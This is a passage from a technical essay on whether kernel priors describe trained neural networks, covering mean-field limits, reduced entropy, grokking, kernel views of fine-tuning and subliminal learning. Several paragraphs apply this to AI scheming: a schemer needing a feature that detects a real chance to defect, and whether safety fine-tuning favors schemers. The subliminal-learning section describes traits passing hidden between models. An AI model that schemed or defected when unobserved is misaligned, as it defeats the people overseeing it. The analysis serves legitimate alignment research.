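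However, the new kernel matched a block whose features were also frozen, so the experiment does not show that feature learning is unnecessary. Sernau expects both the kernel and the frozen block to perform as well as a fully trained block at infinite width, but left that test to future work. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends Yang and Hu's classification to adaptive optimizers and finds that pretraining still doesn't help when features are frozen, so switching to these optimizers doesn't restore transfer.

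Sernau's theorem is right about what a frozen network can represent. Sernau then argues that gradient descent on the output weights can obtain any benefit that feature learning would have brought, because it keeps going as long as the loss can fall. But this only guarantees a low training loss. It doesn't guarantee that, of all the functions that fit the training data, gradient descent will reach the one that feature learning would have found.

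We can calculate what it chooses in a simple case. Suppose a fraction p of the features are perfect, meaning that they equal the correct label, +1 or −1, at every input. The rest are coin flips. There are n training examples, and y is the list of their labels. With infinitely many features, the kernel between training inputs i and j is the average product of the features' values there. The perfect features contribute pyᵢyⱼ. The coin flips contribute 1 − p if i = j and cancel otherwise. So

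K = p yyᵀ + (1 − p) I

K⁻¹y = y / (pn + 1 − p)

and the share of the fitted output that comes from the perfect features is

pn / (pn + 1 − p)

If one feature in a billion is perfect and there are a million examples, that feature's share is 0.1%, so the network hardly uses it even though it would solve the task on its own.

Gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest average squared output weight. To fit the labels with the perfect features alone, one neuron in a billion needs an output weight of a billion, which makes the average square 1/p, also a billion. Fitting them with coin flips alone gives an average square of about n, a million. The mixture with the smallest average square therefore relies almost entirely on coin flips until n approaches 1/p. The perfect features' share of this mixture matches what Simon and colleagues' learnability formula gives for a pattern with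 eigenvalue p and c = (1 − p)/n.

At a new input the coin flips average out to zero, and the output is 0.001 times the correct label. The sign is still right, so classifying by sign alone would produce no errors in this toy model. But a real network's other features, unlike coin flips, vary smoothly with the input and push the output in some direction at new points. Even a slight push the wrong way would outweigh a signal of 0.001.

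To compare the kernel with a prior based on program length, suppose a perfect feature has a probability of 2^(−C) of arising by chance. The kernel needs about 2^C examples before perfect features supply half of its output. A learner that discarded each feature at its first error would need only a little more than C examples, because each example eliminates about half of the remaining features that are right only by chance. For C = 30, the kernel needs about a billion examples, while the other learner needs a few more than 30.

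Useful neurons can easily be this rare. With 30 inputs, the chance that a random neuron's weight vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with a given direction is about three in a trillion. But the toy model treats a partly matching neuron as useless, while a real kernel gets some use from it, so 1/p overstates how many examples a real kernel needs.

Rare features may also matter to the scheming debate. A schemer presumably needs a feature that distinguishes a real chance to defect from an ordinary training case. If such a feature is very rare among random ones, the kernel priors make schemers look almost unlearnable, but a network that builds its own features may learn that feature easily. The same applies to a training saint, which needs features that represent what its developers want.

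The penalty on the perfect features is large only because it squares the output weights. If it used their absolute values instead, fitting the labels with perfect features would incur a penalty of p × 1/p = 1 however rare they were, and no combination of coin flips could fit the labels with a smaller penalty. Yang and Hu cite a toy model in which training penalizes the squared weights in the kernel regime but their absolute values when features can change.

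## The view that another infinite-width limit gives the right prior

Features freeze because the output is multiplied by 1/√N, but an infinitely wide network doesn't need that factor. The mean-field limit uses 1/N instead, so the neurons must change for the network to fit anything. This limit therefore keeps much of the mathematical convenience of infinite width without the frozen features that critics of the kernel priors object to most.

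### Training as a moving distribution of neurons

With one hidden layer, a mean-field network computes

f(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ vⱼ φ(wⱼ·x)

The output is the average of the neurons' contributions, which is zero in a random network. If the target at x is 1, training has to raise this average from 0 to 1, and changes to the neurons that shrink as N grows can't do that.

An average does not depend on the order of the neurons, only on how many there are of each sort. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, therefore replaced the list of neurons with ρ, the distribution of their weights. In the limit,

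f(x) = ∫ v φ(w·x) dρ(v, w)

and training becomes a flow of ρ. Each neuron moves in the direction that increases the correlation between its own contribution and the current error, y − f(x). The other neurons influence it only through f. Since f depends on where all the neurons are, the flow is nonlinear, unlike the linearized training behind the NTK, a contrast that *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-layer ReLU-networks* (2020) also draws. Mei and colleagues proved that SGD stays close to this flow if the steps are small, N is much larger than the number of weights per neuron, and training uses each example only once.

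They tested the theory on two classes of points with the same center in 40 dimensions, one spread nine times as widely as the other. No linear rule can separate such classes. They trained a network of 800 neurons with SGD, and the distribution of the neurons' weight lengths closely matched the numerical solution of the flow.

The squared loss is a convex function of ρ, so every local minimum is global, but training can still get stuck. Mei and colleagues compare the neurons to gas particles, which move continuously and cannot jump. If the neurons occupy two separate regions of weight space, the share in each region stays the same until some cross the gap. *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025) gives a partial guarantee for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If the starting distribution has a density, as a Gaussian does, any distribution the flow converges to is a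 global minimum of the loss. However, the flow might not converge, and if several distributions reach the minimum, the theorem doesn't determine which one training finds.

For some years this theory covered only networks with one hidden layer, as the 2026 post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* describes. Yang's work on maximal update scaling then extended feature-learning limits to deeper networks.

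### Reduced entropy

A random mean-field network outputs almost exactly zero when N is large, so at first sight this limit has no prior over functions. Vaintrob and Hänni recover one by measuring how fast the probability of every other function vanishes. Let L be a network's mean squared error on a target y, averaged over all possible inputs. The probability that a random network has L ≤ ε falls roughly as e^(−Ns), and the rate s is the reduced entropy of the target:

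s(y, ε) = limit of −(1/N) log P(L ≤ ε) as N → ∞

The definition uses the upper limit because the ordinary limit may not exist. The quantity is the negative natural logarithm of the prior probability of representing y to accuracy ε, per neuron. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

As a simple case, suppose every hidden neuron always outputs 1, so that f is the average of N standard normal output weights. This average has variance 1/N, and the probability that it is close to 1 falls as e^(−N/2). The negative log probability of the constant function 1 therefore grows by half a nat per neuron. Under the standard scaling, f would be a standard normal variable at every width, so the negative log probability per neuron would go to zero.

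The measure becomes more interesting when the neurons can change. Take the earlier toy model, in which a fraction p of random features equal the correct label at every input and the rest are coin flips. Suppose a share q of the neurons become perfect features. This costs roughly q ln(1/p) nats per neuron. Their output weights must then average 1/q, which costs another 1/(2q). The total is smallest at about

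s ≈ √(2 ln(1/p))

For p equal to one in a billion, an exact calculation gives 6.0 nats, with 16% of the neurons perfect. If the features were frozen, q would have to stay at one in a billion, and the output weights alone would contribute 500 million nats per neuron. Making the feature far rarer, at one in a billion billion, raises the mean-field figure only to 8.8 nats.

The number of examples needed changes just as much. After we condition on 100 training labels, the perfect features supply about 92% of the fitted output under the mean-field prior, compared with one ten-millionth under the kernel. The number needed therefore grows roughly as ln(1/p) instead of 1/p.

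The prior odds also become extreme as width grows. If two functions fit the data equally well but the prior penalizes one by 0.1 nats per neuron more than the other, then at N = 1,000 the less-penalized function is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as likely. Draws from the NNGP posterior vary even at infinite width, whereas a mean-field posterior almost always concentrates on the least-penalized function that fits the data, unless several are tied.

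### When infinite width and small networks agree

The main theorem of Vaintrob and Hänni shows that, up to polynomial factors, an infinitely wide network can learn only functions that a network of practical size could represent. Otherwise, its unlimited neurons might let it learn functions beyond the reach of any practical network, and a prior taken from it would then be misleading.

The inputs are strings of d bits, as in the parity examples, and the target has values between −1 and 1. The depth L (the number of layers of weights) stays fixed as d grows. The learner is Bayesian: it weights each network by its prior probability times exp(−Nβ × training error), where β sets how strongly errors count. For a family of targets, one for each d, the following are equivalent:

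- The infinitely wide learner reaches an error that tends to zero from a number of random examples polynomial in d.
- A learner of some polynomial width does so too.
- A network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target with an error that tends to zero.

All three hold exactly when the reduced entropy is polynomial in d. Every target has a finite reduced entropy, because a network of width around 2^d can memorize the whole table of answers, but for d = 30 that width is about a billion neurons.

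Half of the proof consists of copying a small network that computes the target into a wide one. The small network has W neurons per layer. The wide network has N neurons per layer, divided into W groups, and all the neurons in a group have nearly the same weights as one neuron of the small network. With one hidden layer, the wide network's average over N neurons then equals the small network's average over W. With more layers, each neuron has N incoming weights from the layer below, but only their W group totals matter. The other N − W directions can stay random, because weights that sum to zero within a group cancel when all the neurons in the group have the same output.

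An exact copy would have probability zero, so each weight gets a small tolerance ρ. The wide network has to fix at most about d + W + 1 numbers per neuron, and fixing them costs

(d + W + 1) ln(1/ρ) + a term polynomial in W and d

nats per neuron. This depends on the size of the small network but not on N, which is why a small network implies a low reduced entropy.

The other half of the proof extracts a small network from an infinitely wide one by subsampling its neurons. With one hidden layer, the output is an average over infinitely many neurons, so a random sample of them gives nearly the same average, as in an opinion poll. If every neuron's contribution lies between −1 and 1 and there are 30 input bits, a standard bound shows that about 5,200 sampled neurons reproduce the output to within 0.1 on all 2³⁰ inputs at once, with 99% probability. The sample can be this small because the required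 size grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

Deeper networks are harder to sample because each neuron takes input from a whole layer whose distribution training has changed, and the change could be spread thinly over a huge number of directions. Vaintrob and Hänni divide the directions by the eigenvalues of the layer's feature kernel. The eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so no more than 100 of them can be as large as 0.01. In the few directions with large eigenvalues, which they call active, the construction keeps what the sampled neurons learned. In the others, which they call lazy, it replaces the learned values with new draws from the prior. They prove that this replacement barely changes the output at any input, because the data have little influence on any lazy direction. A wide mean-field network therefore learns features in a limited number of directions and resembles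 a kernel method in the rest.

Subsampling also explains why the learner generalizes. A small network with bounded weights closely matches the learned function at every input. Such networks compute few enough essentially different functions that polynomially many examples rule out any function that fits the training data but fails elsewhere. Conversely, if the learner succeeds with polynomially many examples, the posterior is at most polynomially far from the prior, because a small network can memorize those examples. This limits the target's reduced entropy, and subsampling then yields a small network that computes the target.

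### Ranking functions by network size

Parities show how far this ordering is from the kernels'. Seven neurons with the tanh activation can compute the parity of six bits out of 30 with a mean squared error below 0.01. Six of them switch at successive values of the sum of the six bits, and the seventh supplies a constant. In a clone, each neuron has 30 incoming weights, a bias and an output weight. Fixing these to within 1% of the prior's standard deviation takes about 155 nats, and the unusually large weights raise the total to about 500 nats per neuron. The parity of 15 bits needs 15 neurons and comes to about 1,300 by the same method. Both figures are upper bounds, since a more efficient network might need fewer nats.

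The mean-field prior's penalty on a parity, measured in nats per neuron, less than triples between six bits and 15. Over the same range, the number of examples a kernel needs to guarantee capturing 90% of the variance of every such parity rises about 260-fold, from 534,000 to 140 million. The two measures have different units, so only their growth is comparable. The 15-bit parity is extremely rough to a kernel because it changes sign whenever any of its bits flips, whereas the mean-field prior treats it as a moderately small network.

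A commenter on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* stresses that the right notion of simplicity here is circuit size, the number of elementary operations wired together, rather than Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program. A short program can run for a very long time, and a network of fixed depth would need an enormous number of neurons to do the same computation. The simplicity argument for scheming would therefore have to compare the sizes of networks instead of the lengths of goal descriptions. Vaintrob and Hänni decline to state the link to circuits as a theorem because their bounds are loose and do not preserve depth.

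Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, reach a related conclusion for transformers, the architecture of most language models. They count a transformer as having learned an algorithm if it keeps working as the problem grows, with only a logarithmic number of additional examples. They derive upper bounds on how much computation such an algorithm can take, and find a bias against the more demanding ones. Transformers do learn some simpler tasks in this sense, including sorting and string matching. The bounds apply at infinite width with either frozen or learned features, so feature learning does not remove the bias against long computations.

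The theorem about small networks is too coarse to compare most pairs of functions. It only separates functions that have polynomial-size networks from functions that don't. If two functions both have small networks, their relative odds depend on their reduced entropies, which the theorem doesn't give. Finding those odds would require calculating both entropies to within a small fraction of a nat per neuron.

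### Where the theorem stops

Most importantly, the theorem describes a Bayesian posterior, and Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that practical training algorithms find it. Practical training can do much worse than the posterior. For example, gradient methods fail to learn the parity of all the input bits, but the Bayesian mean-field learner needs only polynomially many examples because a polynomial-size network can compute this function.

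The toy model shows one way this can happen. Conditioning on data raises the share of perfect features from one in a billion to more than a tenth by reweighting the distribution. Gradient descent has to move neurons there step by step, and the gradient gives no information about which direction to move a coin-flip neuron. Similarly, in the gas picture, the posterior can shift mass from one side of a gap to the other without anything moving through it, while the particles would have to cross.

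Adding noise to training narrows the gap in principle. With noise and a penalty on large weights, Mei and colleagues show that the flow minimizes

½ loss + (λ/2) E|θ|² − (1/β) entropy of ρ

where θ stands for a neuron's weights, λ for the strength of the penalty, and β for the inverse of the noise level. Up to a constant, the last two terms equal 1/β times the relative entropy between ρ and a Gaussian prior, which is the same cost per neuron that the reduced entropy measures for one hidden layer. They prove that noisy SGD generally gets close to this minimum in a number of steps that does not depend on N. But the number may grow with the input dimension, and for the full parity it is presumably enormous.

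Commenters on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* disagree about how much the gap matters in ordinary cases. One expects Bayesian probabilities to govern the statistics of SGD to a significant degree, while another calls SGD "a meaningfully different thing". I think the parity example shows only that SGD can't match the Bayesian probabilities on every target. The mismatch may be limited to unusual targets that give gradient descent no partial credit.

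The other restrictions are more technical. The activation function must be bounded, which excludes ReLU, although ReLU capped at a high value would qualify. The inputs must be distributed uniformly over all d-bit strings, whereas text and images occupy a tiny, structured part of their input spaces.

Depth is a more serious problem because the exponents in the polynomial bounds grow in proportion to L. For example, if the exponent were 2L, a bound for d = 30 would be 810,000 at L = 2 and about 3 × 10²⁹ at L = 10. The theorem therefore gives no useful number for networks with dozens of layers, even if the ordering it describes is right.

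### Corrections for finite width

Another way to get feature learning back is to keep the standard scaling and give up infinite width. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), Roberts, Yaida and Hanin treat the kernel limit as a first approximation and add corrections in powers of 1/N:

p(f) = p₀(f) + p₁(f)/N + p₂(f)/N² + …

Here p(f) is the distribution over trained networks and p₀ is its infinite-width limit. p₀ depends only on the network's starting function and its first derivative with respect to the weights. The 1/N correction also depends on the second and third derivatives. The second derivative describes how the gradients change as the weights move, so with this correction the hidden layers respond to the data. The corrected distribution also depends on the details of the training algorithm, as it does in practice.

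The relative size of the correction depends on the ratio of depth to width, r = L/N. When r is close to zero, the kernel limit is accurate. When r is small but not negligible, the first correction describes the network well. When r is much larger than 1, no such description works, because networks vary too much from one random set of starting weights to another. A network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons has r = 0.01. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* places most practical networks in the range where the first correction is enough.

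This approach stays close to the kernel prior by design. If the correction is about 1%, the patterns a kernel learns easily remain easy to learn, and the ones it ranks very low remain hard. A correction this small seems unlikely to explain how a network of 512 neurons learns a sparse parity almost perfectly when the NTK learns nothing. The expansion is more plausible for networks whose features change a little than for networks that learn new features.

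### Kernels that adapt to the data

*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) shows that feature-learning networks of infinite width can still end up predicting by kernel regression, with a kernel that depends on the training inputs and labels. The paper derives one such kernel for Bayesian learning and another for gradient descent with weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights toward zero. Without weight decay, traces of the random starting weights persist, and the final predictor is not a kernel predictor of this form.

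A linear network shows what the adaptation does. Suppose the training inputs are uncorrelated and equally large, so that the starting kernel gives every pattern of outputs on the training set an eigenvalue of 1. Let γ be the strength of feature learning, with γ = 0 for the frozen limit. For one hidden layer and no noise, the eigenvalue c of the pattern formed by the labels then satisfies

c = 1 + γ²/c

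while all the others stay at 1. At γ = 1 the label pattern's eigenvalue is 1.62, and at γ = 10 it is 10.5. The network has changed its kernel to favor the function it was asked to learn. In deeper networks the effect multiplies from layer to layer.

Lauditi and colleagues compared these adaptive kernels with the frozen ones on photographs of airplanes and cars. With enough examples, the adaptive kernels had lower test loss, and they closely matched trained networks with 5,000 neurons. With very few examples, the frozen kernels sometimes did better because feature learning overfitted.

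Their limit takes the width to infinity while the amount of data stays fixed. Helias and colleagues instead let the number of examples and the width grow in proportion, which produces feature learning even under the standard scaling. In one version of that theory, the data change only the overall scale of the NNGP kernel. As in the two-point example, rescaling a kernel leaves noiseless predictions unchanged, so this version changes the uncertainty but not which functions the average prediction favors. In the more flexible version, the data also change the kernel's shape, which changes the ranking of functions.

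An adaptive kernel is not a prior, because it depends on the training labels. Its large eigenvalues partly reflect what the network has learned, so a function with a large eigenvalue may have been likely from the start, or the data may have raised its eigenvalue. To tell which, we would have to compute a quantity like the reduced entropy from the distribution over weights.

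## Do trained networks leave the kernel regime?

Feature-learning limits and adaptive kernels improve on the NNGP and NTK only if real networks change their features enough to matter. Researchers tested this first by comparing the accuracy of finite networks with that of their kernels, and later by tracking how the kernel changed during training.

### Finite networks against infinite ones

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) ran a large early comparison of finite and infinite networks in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, using CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They tested a fully connected network with three layers of 2,048 neurons and two convolutional networks with eight layers of 512 channels each. One convolutional network flattened its last layer into a list before the output, and the other used global pooling. They trained the finite networks with squared loss,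 a small learning rate and no penalty on the weights. For the infinite networks, they solved the regression formula exactly on 45,000 images. Computing a single kernel for the pooled design took about 1,200 GPU hours.

| Architecture | Finite network | NTK | NNGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.8% | 58.1% | 58.6% |
| Convolutional, flattened | 56.7% | 66.6% | 66.7% |
| Convolutional, pooled | 80.3% | 77.0% | 78.0% |

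*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* gives the usual summary that small finite networks outperform their tangent kernels. In this table, only the pooled design outperforms its tangent kernel.

Most of the fully connected network's deficit comes from its random initialization. Each trained network keeps part of its starting function, which is absent from the kernels' average prediction. Subtracting the starting function from the output raised accuracy from 47.8% to 53.2%, and averaging 64 networks raised it to about 58%, level with the kernels. Averaging also raised the pooled networks' accuracy, to about 84%. Their lead over the kernels depended partly on image preprocessing. With a step that evens out the variance of different pixel patterns, the pooled NNGP reached 83.5% and a single pooled network reached 84.9%.

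The basic setup also made the networks more likely to train as the kernels predict. Lee and colleagues kept the learning rate below a critical value, in the range where wide networks follow their linear approximations. Most practitioners use larger rates and add weight decay, and both changes break the match even in wide networks. Under NTK scaling, the flattened network scored 61.3% with weight decay alone. It scored 75.9%, nine points above its kernels, when the researchers also stopped training early.

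Another of their tests shows more directly that some networks had left the kernel regime. At infinite width, a flattened convolutional network gains nothing from using the same weights at every position, so its kernel has no special tolerance for shifted images. On shifted or cropped test images, the wide flattened network lost accuracy as fast as the fully connected one. A version with 128 channels, trained with weight decay, lost accuracy much more slowly, so it was benefiting from shared weights in a way the kernel cannot.

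Matching accuracy also does not prove that features stayed fixed. Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025), in *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, studied Bayesian networks with one hidden layer in the proportional limit, where width and data grow together. In this limit, the average prediction is that of a GP with a rescaled NNGP kernel. For 1,000 photographs of airplanes and cars, they calculated the distance between the average features of the two classes. Training leaves this distance unchanged at infinite width. In the proportional limit, the labels shift it by a finite amount, and the hidden weights become correlated with one another. A network can therefore measurably learn features while its average predictions keep the form of a GP's. Learned features matter for a prior over functions only if they change the predictions.

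### Cross-entropy loss at infinite width

In Yang and Hu's classification, features don't change during training at infinite width under the standard scaling, because the learning rate has to shrink as 1/width. But *How Width Scaling Affects Neural Networks* (Haas, 2025) found that the best learning rates in practice shrink much more slowly, and training remains stable.

Haas traced the discrepancy to the loss function. Most classifiers and language models use cross-entropy loss, which converts the outputs into probabilities and penalizes a low probability for the right answer. To see why this matters, take a network with at least two hidden layers and let e be the error signal at its output. Under the standard scaling each output weight has a size of about 1/√N. One training step then has two effects:

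- Each of the N weights entering a neuron in the second hidden layer changes by about ηe/√N. These changes line up with the N activations they multiply, so the neuron's input changes by about ηe√N.
- Each output weight changes by about ηe, and these changes line up too, so the output changes by about ηeN.

With η = 1/N, the output moves by a constant amount and the neuron by only 1/√N, so the features stay fixed in the infinite-width limit. Raising η to 1/√N moves the neuron by a constant amount but the output by √N. Under squared loss, e is the gap between output and target, so an output of size √N produces an error of size √N. The next step is then larger still, and training diverges. Under cross-entropy, e is the difference between the predicted and correct probabilities, so it never exceeds 1 however large the output becomes.

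*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) states a theorem that, with cross-entropy loss and a learning rate proportional to 1/√N, the network learns features even in the infinite-width limit. The outputs diverge, but the probabilities remain well defined. Yang and Hu's theorem still holds because it excludes all scalings whose outputs diverge.

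Language models are very wide, but most developers train them with cross-entropy. Even if a model uses the standard scaling, its width isn't enough to show that it is close to the kernel limit, or that the kernel priors describe it. We would have to measure how much its features change.

### Modular addition

The clearest case of a network leaving the kernel regime comes from a toy problem, addition modulo p. Sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 when p = 12. The network receives two numbers, a and b, each as a list of p entries that are all 0 except for a 1 marking the number, and must output their sum modulo p. For p = 113, there are 12,769 possible pairs.

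According to *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026), Power and colleagues introduced this task to deep learning in 2022. Their networks quickly fit the training pairs but did badly on unseen pairs. Much later in training, performance on the unseen pairs rose suddenly to nearly perfect. This delayed generalization is called grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what a one-layer transformer had learned by the end. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) summarizes their finding: the network represents each number by waves of several frequencies and combines them with trigonometric identities. If ω is 2π/p times a whole number, then

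cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb

Because waves repeat, they automatically handle the wraparound in modular addition. The network can score each possible answer c by cos ω(a + b − c), which equals 1 at every frequency only for the correct c. The parts of the network that do this computation formed before test performance jumped. The jump came as training removed the memorized answers, which had been interfering with the general method.

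A kernel built from random weights cannot find this solution. The inner product of two inputs counts how many of their numbers match. The NNGP and NTK of a fully connected network therefore have only three values here, for pairs that share both numbers, one number, or neither. An unseen pair (a, b) shares at most one number with any training pair, so the kernel's score for an answer c has the form

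constant + (a term for a) + (a term for b)

But knowing only a or only b gives no information about the sum, because each row and each column of the addition table contains every answer exactly once. On unseen pairs, a kernel can use only a weak form of elimination, since an answer already seen in one row cannot appear in that row again.

The dimension argument from the parity bound shows how weak this help is. After we subtract the average, the target for one answer lies in a space of (p − 1)² patterns that the kernel treats alike. With n randomly chosen training pairs, a kernel method can capture on average at most n/(p − 1)² of the target's variance. If p = 113 and we train on 30% of the pairs, the kernel misses on average at least 69.5% of the variance over the whole table, compared with 70% for a lookup table that guesses the average for every unseen pair.

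Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, prove a more general theorem that covers every kernel method that treats the p numbers interchangeably, including one that uses the tangent kernel of a finite random network. Unless such a method trains on at least a certain fraction of all possible examples, which is the same for every p, its expected squared error is at least half that of always guessing zero. Whether a similar bound holds for the share of wrong answers is still an open question.

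Symmetry only partly explains why the kernel fails. Mohamadi and colleagues show that ordinary gradient descent on the full network also treats the p numbers interchangeably, yet it can learn the task. The network can build new features from the particular addition table it is given, whereas the kernel's features must serve every scrambled version of the table equally well. The paper also proves that networks can generalize from a fraction of the pairs that shrinks as p grows, about p^(−1/3) up to logarithmic factors, provided they fit the training data with a wide margin relative to their largest weight. The optimizer Adam seems to favor roughly this kind of solution.

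To see when the kernel changes, the same researchers computed the empirical NTK, the tangent kernel of the finite network, at intervals during training. It barely changed while the network memorized the training data, but changed by orders of magnitude more afterwards. Shrinking the starting weights, which forces a network to change its features before it can fit the data, reduced the delay and in some runs eliminated it.

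### What controls the delay

A change in the kernel that coincides with generalization may not cause it. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, tested whether it does by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. As in Chizat and colleagues' work, a large α makes training lazy without changing the architecture or the data. On Nanda's one-layer transformer, trained with cross-entropy and a variant of Adam, lowering α eliminated the delay before generalization, and raising it made the delay longer. The same adjustment also worked on handwritten digits.

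They also found a case simple enough to analyze, in which the target is the square of a D-dimensional input's component along one direction. The NTK needs on the order of D² examples to learn this target, as it does for other quadratic functions, and a network that learns features needs far fewer. With an intermediate amount of data, the network first fitted a linear function, which made its test error rise. After 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data, its hidden weights turned toward that direction and the test error fell.

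This example also counts against explanations that attribute grokking to shrinking weights or adaptive optimizers. The network used plain gradient descent with no weight decay, and its weights grew. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large starting weights had seemed important because they make training lazy. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal role of weight size as unclear, but the two-stage account now has a firmer mathematical basis. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyzes a fast phase that converges toward the lazy solution, then a much slower one that moves toward the feature-learning solution.

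Kumar and colleagues also observed that final test error was lower when the starting kernel suited the task less well, because the network had to learn new features instead of relying on its initial ones. This makes it harder to predict a trained network from its starting kernel.

Grokking does not show that ordinary networks spend a long time in the kernel regime. *Position* (2025) calls it a special case of poor initialization in the lazy regime. Methods that take a network out of that regime at the start also remove the delay in generalization. A well-scaled network may learn features from its first training steps. Modular addition is also an unusually bad task for kernels, with no noise and no useful similarity between neighboring numbers.

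Still, the example shows that a prior based on the starting kernel can mispredict the result of training. The memorized table and the wave-based method both fit every training pair, so the data do not determine which one the network learns. The starting kernel favors something close to the table, which is also what the network learns at first, but the final network uses the wave-based method.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

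The kernel picture is more likely to hold after pretraining. Fine-tuning usually starts from a language model that already has rich features, and it often uses little data, so the weights may not need to move far. We can test this by computing the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights and checking whether regression with that kernel reproduces the result of fine-tuning.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, compared the kernel with fine-tuning for RoBERTa-base, a language model that fills in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class and phrased each task as a blank to fill. For a film review, the model chose between "great" and "terrible". The kernel reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's accuracy on 12 of the 14 tasks. With 64 examples per class, it scored 89.2% on one set of film reviews,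 against 89.7% for fine-tuning.

Similar accuracy could be a coincidence, so the researchers checked two further conditions. The model's linear approximation had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel had to stay similar before and after. Eight tasks consistently met all the conditions. The researchers chose the thresholds by hand, and the kernel threshold is loose. It allows an average relative change of up to 2, so entries could change by more than their original size and still count as fixed.

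How closely the kernel matches fine-tuning depends heavily on the prompt. On some tasks where the kernel came within three points of fine-tuning with a prompt, the gap grew to as much as 16 points when a newly added output layer replaced the prompt. The kernel also did poorly at sorting questions by type, scoring 77.8% against 93.2% for fine-tuning, and there the prompt was only a colon. Malladi and colleagues proved a theorem that fits this pattern. If wider pretrained models come ever closer to solving a task before fine-tuning, then under mild conditions fine-tuning becomes a kernel method as width grows, because the remaining errors are so small that the model hardly has to change.

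Because of that condition, the result covers only tasks that the pretrained model can almost do already. The experiments also used just one small model and a few dozen examples per class. The result therefore gives little reason to expect kernel behavior from long reinforcement learning that teaches a model something new.

Even where the kernel picture holds, pretraining changes the prior that earlier sections derived from random weights. The prior mean becomes the pretrained model's function, and the kernel gives large eigenvalues to whatever patterns pretraining has made easy to adjust. In modular addition, for example, suppose that a network's kernel after grokking depended only on the sums of the two pairs it compares. All pairs with the same sum would then count as one input. With p = 113, one example of each sum, or 113 in total, would determine any new function of the sum, such as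 whether it is below 50. The random-weight kernel would need most of the 12,769 pairs.

A kernel calculation might therefore describe safety fine-tuning accurately even if the parity bounds and the preference for low frequencies did not apply to it. To know whether fine-tuning favors a schemer, we would need the kernel of the pretrained model, which depends on everything the model learned in pretraining.

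### Subliminal learning

The particular starting weights can also matter when one model learns from another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues reported that a "student" model can pick up traits from a "teacher" by imitating outputs that have nothing to do with those traits. They also proved a theorem that explains how this can happen when the two models start from the same weights. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) describes the theorem as a statement about a single step of gradient descent.

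The core of the argument is short. Let δ be the change in the teacher's weights since the shared start, and let J be the table of gradients of the imitated outputs at that start. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by Jδ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

Δθ = η JᵀJδ, so that δ·Δθ = η |Jδ|² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's. If the teacher took a small gradient step on some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or, at worst, leaves it unchanged to first order. This holds for any training inputs, including random noise. If the student and teacher start from different weights, their gradients no longer match and the guarantee no longer holds.

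*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same mechanism as an empirical tangent kernel that connects two sets of outputs. Each network has ordinary outputs for classifying digits and extra "ghost" outputs. The teacher is trained to classify digits, with no training on its ghost outputs, and the student is trained only to imitate those ghost outputs on noise images. The kernel measures how much correcting a ghost output on a noise image changes the digit outputs on a real image. This influence passes entirely through the hidden layers that the outputs share. Having few ghost outputs limits how much of the teacher's learning can reach the student.

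Kitkana and Arora tested whether the one-step argument holds over a full training run. Their students imitated three extra outputs on noise images and then classified handwritten digits with 55% accuracy on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The average cosine similarity between the imitation gradient and the gradient for learning digits was only 0.0075, but two random directions among the network's 270,000 weights typically have a similarity of about 0.002. When the researchers removed the aligned part of each step, the student imitated the extra outputs as well as before but its accuracy fell to 10%, so the digit learning had come from a tiny but persistent first-order effect.

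The theorem does not guarantee this persistence. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats it as a local result that applies near the shared starting point. As the teacher moves further from that point, its outputs at first give the student a clearer signal, but with more movement the student may recover a smaller fraction of what the teacher learned.

Language models fit the first-order account less well. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told a Qwen model with seven billion parameters to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy on 10,000 of these sequences. For most runs they used LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a low-rank correction to each. When the animal was the wolf, the rate at which the fine-tuned copy named it rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but only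 to 10.3% at rank 512. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the transfer disappeared.

The effect also weakened sharply when the instructions at the start of the prompt differed between training and testing. At rank 32, the wolf rate fell to 12.9% without those instructions. A kernel could explain this drop, since inputs that share text tend to have similar gradients. The dependence on rank is harder to explain. Malladi and colleagues proved that, in the kernel regime, LoRA with a high enough rank has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning. That is consistent with the weak effect at rank 512 but does not explain why a much lower rank produces a strong one.

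The shared-start theorem also does not apply directly to this experiment. The teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its prompt, so δ was zero. The theorem can explain how a trait passes from a teacher whose weights have changed, but the transfer that Nief and colleagues measured needs another explanation.

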